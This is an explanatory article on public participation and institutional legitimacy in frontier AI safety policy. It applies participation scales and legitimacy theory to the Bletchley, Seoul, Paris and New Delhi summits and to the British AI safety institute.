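# Public participation in frontier AI safety policy and the legitimacy of its institutions

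## What public participation and legitimacy mean in frontier AI policy

Public participation in frontier AI safety policy is the role of ordinary people, as opposed to officials, companies and specialists, in decisions about how governments test, judge and limit the most capable AI systems. The subject is new. In 2023 the British government hosted the first major international summit on AI safety and founded the first state-backed institute for studying advanced AI, and other governments followed with their own. Legitimacy concerns whether such bodies have a good claim to make their decisions, and whether people accept that claim.

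Participation and legitimacy are easy to confuse, but a government can consult widely and still create a body that hardly anyone accepts. A body can also become popular even though nobody asked for it. Most of the terms for distinguishing the two come from American city planning in the 1960s and from debates about the European Union.

### Frontier AI and the institutes that test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model, such as those behind well-known chatbots, can write, program and answer questions without being designed for any single task. Which models count as frontier changes as more capable ones are released. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's testing body, compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which companies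 keep on their own servers. On cyber tasks, two recent open models performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A six-month public consultation on a frontier model's abilities can therefore end after open models with similar abilities are available for anyone to download.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out three jobs for the British institute: evaluating models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The evaluations were to cover misuse (such as help with a chemical weapon), effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. The institute, since renamed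 the AI Security Institute, reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before companies release them.

A regulator applies binding rules and can typically demand documents, fine a company or keep a product off the market. The British institute can do none of this. The UK government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Companies share information with it voluntarily. When its testers find something alarming, the developer and ministers decide how to respond.

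A body with so little power may still need a public mandate. The government's list of things to evaluate includes bias, manipulation and effects on democracy, and deciding what counts as a manipulative answer is partly a judgement about values. Staff time is also limited, so an institute that spends it on biological weapons rather than on chatbots' psychological effects partly determines which dangers ministers will hear about.

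### How much say: five levels and a ladder

Practitioners who plan public consultations mostly use a scale from the International Association for Public Participation, or IAP2 (2018). Each of its five levels includes a promise from the decision-maker to the public. The techniques in the last column are IAP2's own examples for the first two levels. The rest come from *IAP2 Spectrum Explained*, a staff guide from the City of Raleigh, North Carolina.

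| Level | What the decision-maker sets out to do | Promise to the public | Typical techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced information about the problem and the options | "We will keep you informed" | Fact sheets, websites, open houses |
| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns, and report how the input influenced the decision | Public comment, surveys, focus groups, public meetings |
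| Involve | Work with people throughout, so that officials understand their concerns and consider them | To make the options reflect those concerns, and report how the input influenced the decision | Workshops, deliberative polls |
| Collaborate | Share the work of developing options and choosing among them | To build people's recommendations into the decision "to the maximum extent possible" | Citizen advisory committees, consensus building |
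| Empower | Hand over the final decision | "We will implement what you decide" | Citizen juries, ballots |

The level of a participation exercise depends more on the promise made to participants than on the technique used. Raleigh's guide puts citizen juries under "empower", but if a minister is free to shelve the jury's report, nobody has made the jurors the promise that level requires, and the exercise belongs at a lower one. "Consult" also requires more than everyday usage suggests. An agency that collects ten thousand comments and then announces a decision without explaining how the comments affected it has not reached "consult", the second of the five levels. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) used this scale in *Lost in Translation* to grade governments' calls for comment on AI.

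IAP2 is revising the scale. *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (Bankhead, 2026), written by a consultant who took part in the discussions, describes the proposed changes. The working group recommends removing "inform" as a level, because one-way communication gives nobody any influence, and renaming "consult" to "providing input", because "consult" carries legal weight in many countries. It submitted its recommendations in late July 2026, and IAP2 had not adopted them when Bankhead wrote.

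In the older, harsher tradition, Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) defines participation as power and ranks eight forms of it by how much power citizens actually get. Arnstein drew on experience as a chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials set out to "educate" or "cure" people, and Arnstein refused to count them as participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are "tokenism" because people may hear and speak, or even sit on a board where the other members can outvote them, but the powerful still decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens real weight in the decision.

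Arnstein accepted that asking for opinions can be a legitimate step, but called consultation on its own a "sham" because nothing obliges anyone to act on the answers. One example was a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a Model Cities grant. Residents demanded to know why they had had no part in drawing up the proposal. The official in charge replied that they would be deeply involved once the money came through, then held a "vote" by asking who was in favour of a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. Consultation can still change a plan, as it did in Denver. Because local storekeepers overcharged poor residents, planners there had assumed that the residents needed lessons in how to shop. After the residents explained that the same storekeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, the planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions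 instead.

The two scales look alike, but their creators disagree about what a low position means. IAP2's Australasian branch holds that different levels are legitimate depending on the goals, time, resources and how much people care about the decision. Arnstein argued that stopping at consultation leaves the status quo in place. She also acknowledged that her ladder is a simplification, because neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs.

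It also fits frontier AI imperfectly because the residents of New Haven and Denver knew their own streets better than the planners did, while few members of the public know how to test whether a model can help someone make nerve agents. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run some national security tests, because the tests require very sensitive information. It is hard to imagine citizens controlling such tests, but much easier to imagine them deciding which harms an institute should look for first.

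### Elections, stakeholder meetings, open calls and lotteries

Officials who say that they have "heard from the public" may mean any of several quite different things.

An election lets every adult citizen take part and authorises a government to act, but it shows little about what voters think of any particular policy. Voters choose between parties on tax, health care and many other issues, so a winner who then founds an AI institute can claim a general mandate for it but can hardly claim that voters endorsed the institute specifically.

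Stakeholder meetings are usually by invitation, and the guests speak for organisations such as companies, unions, charities and universities. These guests often know a great deal, and they have interests to defend. Consulting them is different from consulting the public, though official language can blur the difference. Vivien Schmidt (2013) notes in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* that the European Commission, as part of an effort to look more legitimate, has used "civil society" to describe interest groups including business, which the term normally leaves out.

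Anyone may respond to an open call for comment. In the United States, the practice goes back to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments before the rules become final. Few people respond, and according to Aaronson and Moreno, those who do tend to be policy insiders who already have a voice in the capital. The comments may contain an argument that officials had missed, but they cannot show what the population thinks because the commenters selected themselves.

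A citizens' assembly uses a lottery to deal with self-selection. The organisers draw a group that mirrors the population, give its members evidence and time to argue, and ask them for recommendations. Because the members are few and unelected, their claim to speak for others rests on their resemblance to the population.

Consultation collects the opinions people already hold, while deliberation gives them a chance to change their minds by hearing evidence and arguing about it. Arnstein's article shows why this matters. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods repeatedly found that mothers most wanted tot-lots, small playgrounds for young children, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else was possible. Arnstein thought the playgrounds might not have ranked so high if the women had known that free health insurance was an option. The problem is probably worse for frontier AI, since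 few people know what a government could ask of a developer. Deliberation also has weaknesses, because the organisers pick the witnesses and frame the question, and the millions of people who don't take part haven't heard the evidence that changed participants' minds.

### Legitimacy as a fact and as a right

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two senses of legitimacy in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (2007). In the empirical sense, an authority is legitimate if people comply because they believe they should, rather than because they fear punishment. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if there are good arguments that they ought to comply, even when a decision hurts them and they could easily evade it. Empirical legitimacy is hard to measure because poll answers are only a loose guide to behavior, and obedience may come from fear.

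In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) applies the empirical sense of legitimacy to AI and argues that good performance does not produce it. The main example is social media, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis, because people also ask what right someone had to set its objectives.

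Scharpf's test of willing compliance is of very little use for judging whether the public accepts an AI safety institute, because the institute issues no orders to the public. Silence from people who have never heard of the institute is also poor evidence of consent. Developers do comply, by voluntarily handing over models, but this shows only that companies find the institute acceptable, or at least useful.

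### Input, output and process

Legitimacy in the normative sense depends on what arguments could establish a right to decide, though who holds that right over AI is disputed. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) takes two such arguments from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Government *by* the people provides input legitimacy, meaning that decisions bind people because they grew out of their own preferences. Decisions can also bind people because they serve the common interest by dealing with problems that people could not solve individually, through markets or by voluntary cooperation. Scharpf calls this output legitimacy, or government *for* the people, and includes in it the courts, rights and other checks that stop officials from serving themselves or a majority from abusing a minority.

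Schmidt added "throughput", or process legitimacy, which concerns what happens between input and output. It depends on whether the people running a procedure do so competently and openly, answer for what they do, and give outside groups fair access. Transparency alone does not amount to accountability, which also requires a specific forum, such as a parliament, that can question those in charge. Schmidt counts regular consultation of organised interests as part of process, so a well-balanced stakeholder meeting improves the process but does not stand in for the voters. Deliberation is harder to classify. Scharpf describes it as a bridge between input and output, because its rules for discussion are supposed to make reasonable conclusions more likely.

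Schmidt argues that strong output legitimacy can make up for weak input legitimacy, and vice versa. A good process can't make up for weakness in either, but a corrupt, incompetent or biased one undermines both. This is a theory about the European Union, so applying it to AI institutes is a reasonable guess that still needs evidence.

In an invented example, a country of ten million people sets up an institute with eighty engineers to test new models. In their second year they discover that a chatbot will guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and the developer fixes the fault before release. The institute does very well on output but badly on input, because no party mentioned it at an election, nobody outside the ministry had a say in what it tests, and the staff have no way to respond when parents turn out to worry mainly about chatbots that befriend their children. Many people would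 forgive all this because the institute found the nerve agent fault. Then a newspaper reports that the director owns shares in the developer and withheld two other findings. The fault was still fixed, but people now have reason to doubt everything else the institute has told them.

That case is simplified because it involves only one country. Scharpf's 1998 paper is about decisions that affect people across borders. When the German central bank set interest rates, the effects could include unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for the policy. Frontier models also affect people across borders. A company trains a model in one country, an institute tests it in another, and people use it in many more. Even an institute with excellent input legitimacy at home would have heard from only a small share of the people its work affects.

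### Four questions for every case

Four questions turn these ideas into something that a reader can check against the record of a particular summit, institute or consultation.

1. At what stage did the public enter? People who arrive before officials have settled the agenda can change what the decision is about. In New Haven the residents arrived after the proposal existed, and all that remained was to approve it.
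2. Who took part? Invited organisations, self-selected commenters and people drawn by lottery support different claims about what "the public" wants, and a large number of participants does not turn one kind into another.
3. Did the decision-maker have to respond? A legal duty to reply is stronger than a published promise, which is stronger than goodwill. A duty to reply is still weaker than a duty to do what people recommended.
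4. What changed as a result? Officials often say that comments "informed" a decision, which is nearly impossible to check. Denver sets a better standard, because there one can name the plan before the residents spoke and the plan afterwards. Even a visible change may have had other causes, so the best evidence is a stated reason that links the change to what people said.

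## The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, 2023 and 2024

The first AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The British government convened it, chose its subject and drew up the guest list. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set their own limits on how much risk from their models was acceptable.

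### Who set the agenda and who got in

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) dates the publication of the summit's five objectives to 4 September. That week Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened formal engagement with outside groups. Their views could still affect the programme but came too late to shape the objectives. Sunak's two representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the civil servant Jonathan Black, began talks with other governments and the leading AI companies, and Donelan held a roundtable with civil society organisations.

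In its public introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government gave the focus as misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of human control over advanced systems. Officials accepted that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were risks too, but left them to existing international talks and each country's domestic policy. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak explained the emphasis on catastrophe by saying that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it came about.

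Clifford announced that there would be about 100 places. According to Tech Monitor, the plan was to split them roughly between ministers, chief executives of frontier AI companies, academics and "representatives of international civil society". About 150 people came. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list has 27 visiting governments, seven multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and 40 companies and industry groups. Besides universities and the Royal Society, the 46 included groups that work on catastrophic risk, such as the Centre for AI Safety, and well-known critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

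Clifford had said that the only companies present would be those "building the most powerful models", as the technology news site UKTN reported in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The final list was broader, and included Sony, Salesforce, the data company Palantir and the German defence start-up Helsing alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list included TechUK, the trade association for British technology firms, but no trade unions.

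Outsiders had little time to object to any of this. Nine days before the summit, Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* (2023) described repeated attempts by The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, to get the names of attendees. The technology department replied that it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so far ahead. The list was public by 31 October, the day before the summit began.

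### What people without an invitation could do

The government partnered with four institutions on official events in October. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, discussed British strengths in AI safety. The British Academy discussed AI for the public good, techUK discussed opportunities and risks as the technology sector saw them, and the Royal Society looked for risks across the sciences. Officials added more events to meet demand, bringing the total to 24. Hundreds of people and organisations attended, mostly from business, charities, research and the media.

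The public could put questions to Clifford on X and to Donelan on LinkedIn, and watch a livestream of the opening speeches. Question-and-answer sessions like these let people find out what officials think and perhaps share their own views. They sit close to "inform" on the IAP2 scale, since nobody promised to report what difference the questions made.

In its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summary of pre-summit engagement, the UK government nevertheless called the whole programme an "ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue". The summary records what people said at the events, on subjects from deepfakes to technical standards, but warns against reading any of it as a majority view. The closest it comes to a response is a promise that the government's new AI Safety Institute would look at the risks participants had raised, including bias and disinformation. Some participants had asked for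 something the programme lacked, telling officials that the government needed to hear public views and that engaging citizens was central to getting representative information.

A week after the summit, ministers told Parliament that the discussions had allowed "a range of voices to be heard in shaping the key policy decisions" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They named no decision that had changed as a result. The government had also consulted the public earlier on a white paper about regulating AI, but that consultation dealt with the domestic framework, and ministers had not yet published their reply when the summit opened.

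### The open letter

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak to call the summit "a missed opportunity". Three groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions; Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights; and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. Connected by Data also ran a citizens' panel that week.

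The signatories made two complaints in the full text, which the TUC published. First, they wrote that the communities and workers most affected by AI had been "marginalised" and that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". Second, they thought the summit paid too much attention to speculation about remote existential dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", when people were already losing their jobs because of algorithmic decisions, being judged bad credit risks because of their postcode, and living under biometric surveillance. They wanted those most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

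*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, by Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, gives a long list of signatories that includes human rights organisations such as Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International, as well as consumer groups, academics and union federations. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* adds members of the House of Lords. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, the International Trade Union Confederation alone represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories. The same article names two recent outside advisers to the government: Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, interim chair of the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation until the government disbanded that board in September.

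A federation's signature is evidence of what its leaders think is good for its members, but it is not the same as asking 191 million people. The letter's signatories were stakeholders, and they mostly demanded to be included. Even so, they had a far better claim to speak for workers than anyone on the guest list.

The complaint about exclusion is well supported for unions but less so for civil society as a whole. AI Now and Mozilla signed the letter, yet the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation were on the guest list. It seems fair to call the invitations selective. Some of the coordinators used "excluded" in their press statements, which is too strong for everyone except the unions and the affected communities.

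The programme's choice of risks was less narrow than the signatories had feared. One roundtable dealt with AI's effects on society, and its participants described those effects as an existential threat to democracy and human rights. The safety institute's staff also demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user's wording suggested a working-class background. But that roundtable was only one of four on risk, and the meeting's stated focus was on other risks. No official has linked the roundtable to anything outsiders said, so it is hard to count it as a result of the consultation.

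### What governments and companies settled

Three things came out of Bletchley that later policy would build on, and the government put none of them to public consultation first.

The best-known summit document is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which the signatories, including China and the United States, affirmed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) had reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to adopt the word "catastrophic". The countries also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in response, and meet again. They wrote that nations, international bodies, companies, civil society and academia would all need to work together, but did not include the public in that list. The declaration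 is not binding, as Clifford confirmed to MPs, but it gave governments a common description of the problem, and how a problem is described strongly influences which solutions seem relevant.

The testing arrangement was smaller but more practical. Ten countries, the European Union and the main Western AI companies took part. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out a plan for governments to make sure that outside testers examine new models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. The companies agreed to support this. Clifford told MPs that they would provide access to models in the form the public would get, without handing over the weights (the trained parameters), and that they could, in theory, "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The arrangement gave the new British institute no right to test models, so its access depended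 on the companies' continued cooperation.

The third product was the "State of the Science" report, an international review of what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would chair it, academics would write it, and a panel of experts nominated by the participating countries would advise. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The lack of public consultation matters least for this product, because governments had asked for a summary of evidence without policy recommendations, and public opinion is poor evidence of whether a model can design a pathogen. However, the report would also identify research priorities, which depend partly on what people care about.

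In the roundtable summaries from the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants at one table recommended that governments "actively seek to include a wide cross section of citizens", for example on advisory boards. At another table, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, the scientists concluded, "We need to hear from the public". Nobody at the summit had to act on these suggestions.

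Academics at King's College London gave the Bletchley Park summit mixed reviews in *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). Raquel Iniesta, a statistician, thought it had exceeded expectations for a first meeting. Steven Jiawei Hai regretted that more developing countries had not taken part and that small firms were left out of the detailed discussions. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought Sunak could point to a summit that had met its aims, "albeit narrow ones".

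### Do the organisers' reasons hold up?

Clifford's simplest reason for a short guest list was that Bletchley Park is small. That is a good reason to invite few people, although about 150 attended in a space supposedly meant for 100. But the venue's size has no bearing on whether to hold a public process beforehand, such as a call for written comments.

He also wanted a tightly focused meeting. If the subject is how to test a model for help with bioweapons, it makes sense to invite people who understand models and bioweapons. But the critics were disputing the choice of subject, and the need for experts on it doesn't justify how the government chose it. The government had to decide that this meeting would cover biological attacks and leave job losses and discrimination to other forums. That decision required some technical knowledge and a lot of judgement about what matters, and the public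 could have contributed to that judgement.

The companies' presence is easier to defend, because nobody else could offer access to the models. Clifford denied that the government was helping them "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller rivals, and argued that firms with potentially dangerous systems ought to face scrutiny. By that argument, the companies were there partly to be questioned. This explains why they needed seats, but not why unions could not have had a few of the seats that went to firms with no frontier model.

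The need to include China is a better argument for closed doors. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, Clifford recalled that the government had thought it "wasn't credible" to discuss international AI governance without inviting China, and that the decision to invite it was unpopular with some in Sunak's party. Diplomats who distrust each other rarely compromise in public. This argument applies to the declaration and the scientific report, both of which China supported, but not to the testing arrangement, because China did not attend that session. Clifford told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that the organisers had always planned a separate session on the second day for "like-minded" countries, with its own invitation list. Chinese and Western AI companies served different markets, and intrusive testing required governments that already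 cooperated on security. Those are sensible reasons to leave China out, but they also mean that the need to accommodate China cannot explain the secrecy of that session. Even when a negotiation must be confidential, a government can ask its citizens beforehand what it should try to achieve.

Lack of time is the one argument that counts against a public process. Much more powerful models were due in 2024. Clifford also thought that the summit had taken place in a brief period when China felt behind in AI and was willing to talk, and he doubted that even the declaration would have been possible by the following May. If he was right, a year of citizens' assemblies could have prevented the world's first joint statement on the subject.

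A call for comments in July would have required few resources, though, and the government had roughly five months between the announcement and the summit. Judging by what Aaronson and Moreno found about such calls, most replies would have come from organisations that already follow AI policy, probably including many that later signed the letter. The government would then have read their objections in August, before it published the objectives, instead of two days before the summit. Urgency is also a weaker argument against consultation for later meetings, because Korea and France had agreed to host the next two by the end of the Bletchley summit.

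Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with Clifford, thought the press had "massively oversold" the conflict between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones. He may well be right, since both groups were on the guest list. When asked about outside advice, he said the government aimed for an open approach to "bringing in expertise from all the different parts of the industry". The organisers seem to have worked hard at this and consulted widely, but they treated consulting people who knew something about AI as consulting the public.

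### Seoul and the promise about thresholds

The United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was smaller and partly online, and academic and civil society attendance fell far more than corporate attendance. The figures below come from the Bletchley guest list and the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participant list.

| On the official list | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
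|---|---|---|
| Governments, including hosts | 28 | 20 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | 9 |
| Companies and industry groups | 40 | 18 |

The Seoul summit's main product was a set of voluntary promises from 16 companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, who had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish safety frameworks. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company could reduce it. The companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

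That is a serious promise, and its strength depends on where the thresholds are. Suppose a company expects a new model to speed up drug research but also to make a chemical attack slightly more likely. Specialists can try to estimate both effects, but how much extra danger to accept in return for the drugs is a different kind of question, and the people who would bear the danger have an interest in the answer.

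The text of the commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leaves it to companies to set their own thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. It does not define who else counts as trusted, so in practice each company chooses its own advisers. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for most signatories was the United States. People in Kenya or Brazil who use the models have no way to take part in the process.

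Companies at the Seoul summit promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and judging whether the companies' frameworks are adequate. A company could keep this promise by stating that it does not involve the public. The companies also agreed to explain how they had arrived at their thresholds, which helps critics. But they may withhold information if sharing it would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* highlighted this exception at the time.

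Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, hoped that publishing the frameworks would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Bengio welcomed the commitments but thought they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them. Governments at Seoul also planned to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The UK government said they would draft proposals with companies, civil society and academia in time for the French summit, but the plan again included no role for the public.

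The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials had added more signatories by 7 February 2025, days before the French summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among the original signatories that published frameworks that month. At the end of 2026, the leading developers still write their own thresholds and decide themselves whether a model has crossed one. The Seoul commitments do not require them to ask the public where those thresholds should be.

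## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025 and 2026

The next two summits each reached far more people than the Bletchley Park summit, which had a closed guest list. France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and five organisations asked the public for ideas through a website beforehand. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026 and let the general public attend.

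### How the Paris consultation worked

The five organisers, who worked in partnership with the summit, were Sciences Po, a Paris university; the AI & Society Institute; the French Digital Council, which advises the government; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; and Make.org, whose online platform collects and ranks proposals from the public. The Future Society described the consultation as the most extensive engagement in preparing any global AI summit so far, which seems right, given how little the first two hosts had done.

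From September to 4 November 2024, visitors to the website could answer the question "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public ..." with a short proposal, or vote on other people's proposals. They could vote "agree", "disagree" or neutral, and add a label such as "realistic" or "nonsense!". Make.org's results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), lists 11,661 participants, 649 proposals and 121,325 votes. Make.org's *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024) gives the same numbers of participants and votes but only 575 proposals, of which 502 passed validation. Participants cast about ten votes each on average, so most judged only a small fraction of the proposals.

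Make.org put proposals with more than 60% of votes in favour into a "consensus zone", and those with less support and more than 15% of votes against into a "controversy zone". Analysts then applied stricter cut-offs. A popular proposal needed more than 63% in favour, while a controversial one needed less than 55% in favour and more than 20% against. The analysts grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones, and an algorithm ranked the ideas using the votes and labels.

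Suppose 200 people vote on a proposal, with 130 in favour, 40 against and 30 neutral. Support is 65%, so the proposal counts as popular. If 20 of the supporters had voted neutral instead, support would have been 55% and opposition still 20%, and the proposal would have appeared under neither heading, even though most voters supported it.

The consultation was open to anyone who came across it, so participants were self-selected. Make.org's report gives their age, gender and status (about 90% took part as ordinary citizens) but not how they heard about the consultation. People aged 55 and over were overrepresented, casting 53% of the votes though they make up 42% of the population. Those aged 25 to 44 make up 29% of the population but cast 18% of the votes. Men cast 50% of the votes, women 46% and non-binary people 4%.

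The population figures come from INSEE, France's national statistics office. The Future Society described the participants as coming from around the world, but comparing them with the French population makes sense only if most of them lived in France. Because they volunteered, they would not have been representative even if they had matched the population perfectly on age and gender. They also voted without discussing the proposals first, so this was consultation rather than deliberation.

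Alongside the public website, The Future Society consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. The priorities published from the whole exercise included a report card on whether AI companies had kept their commitments, clear thresholds for oversight, and ways for civil society and poorer countries to take part in governance. These are more specific than most of the popular ideas from the website, and two of them directly concern the promises companies made in Seoul.

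### What happened to the most popular idea

The idea with the highest approval, at 86%, was "Monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society". It included the slogan "control AI before it controls us" and combined 34 proposals about keeping AI under human control, preventing a "potential loss of control", and stopping AI from interfering in human decisions.

The 86% is an average across the proposals that remained after Make.org had removed the less popular ones, so it was bound to be high. It does not measure the share of participants who wanted AI monitored. The heading is also so broad that it is hard to disagree with, like the health clinic that the New Haven official put to a "vote". Still, this was the largest group of popular proposals and the best liked, and the fear of losing control recurs throughout it.

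Make.org promised to analyse the results and submit them to the summit's working groups. The best documented group dealt with global governance. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, says the group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months. If it finished by the time of the summit, it must have started by about July 2024, two months before the public could submit anything. The citizens' report came out on 21 November, less than three months before leaders met. No working group had promised to reply to it, and there seems to be no published reply.

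The final text does not make the public consultation's influence any clearer. According to a note from the Council of the EU (2025), European delegations had the statement on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories support AI that is "human-centric" and "safe, secure and trustworthy". In one short paragraph on safety, they praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the companies' voluntary commitments, and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They do not mention human control, loss of control or the public consultation.

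Some other popular ideas have a closer match.

| Popular idea | What participants proposed | Closest item in the Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor AI's expansion | Human control over AI and its development | General support for "human-centric" and safe AI |
| Harmonise ethics and global governance | A common ethical framework, and reports like those on climate change | Renewed commitment to a United Nations scientific panel on AI |
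| Manage the impact on work | Anticipating job losses and helping those affected | A network of observatories to study AI and jobs |
| Limit environmental damage | Public information on energy use, and cleaner data centres | An observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency |

None of these matches is good evidence of influence. The United Nations had agreed to the scientific panel separately, and the future of work was one of the summit's own five themes. Nobody has published drafts from before and after the consultation for comparison, or cited a citizen's proposal as the reason for a change. The observatories might well exist even if nobody had voted.

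On 11 February, several organisations held an official side event on civil society's role in AI governance that built on the consultation's findings, according to Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank that co-hosted it. A survey followed in April. The consultation gave campaigners material for further work, which is much less than changing what governments signed.

### Did the public ask for less safety?

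The change of name from "Safety" to "Action" was deliberate. According to Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, by a member of the summit's steering committee, the French government chose to move away from the focus on safety towards open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Discussion of frontier risks, especially loss of human control, mostly took place at some of the roughly 100 side events.

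Many civil society groups that had welcomed Bletchley were dismayed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the statement. The British government refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security. The United States also refused, reportedly because it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed, including China.

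The consultation gave France some support for a broader agenda. Participants cared about schools, jobs, personal data, health and the environment, and a summit limited to bioweapons and AI systems escaping human control would have left out most of what they wrote. Attendees interviewed for Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* agreed that Paris had made more room for competing visions of AI, but they were also worried by a push towards deregulation.

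It gave much less support to the enthusiasm. Governance accounted for 14% of the themes participants raised and regulation for 10%, against 6% for innovation. Stronger legal frameworks had 81% approval. The largest group of proposals on any subject, 56 of them, were for using AI to simplify paperwork, but this idea was among the controversial ones. One such proposal, to use AI to simplify all administrative procedures, split voters evenly, with 43% for and 43% against.

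Even the proposal "We need to stop using AI" got more agreement than disagreement, by 49% to 39%. Make.org classed it as controversial, in line with its rules. The voters selected themselves and different people voted on different proposals, so the results are weak evidence of what the French public wants. But nobody could reasonably read them as a request to talk less about controlling AI, particularly since the question had invited people to think about AI's benefits.

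The experts' priorities support the same conclusion. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and a report card would have shown which had done so and how well. According to CSIS, many complied, but none presented its framework there. The signatories only noted the commitments.

### New Delhi opens its doors

The Indian government's summit in New Delhi was open to the general public, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley Park.

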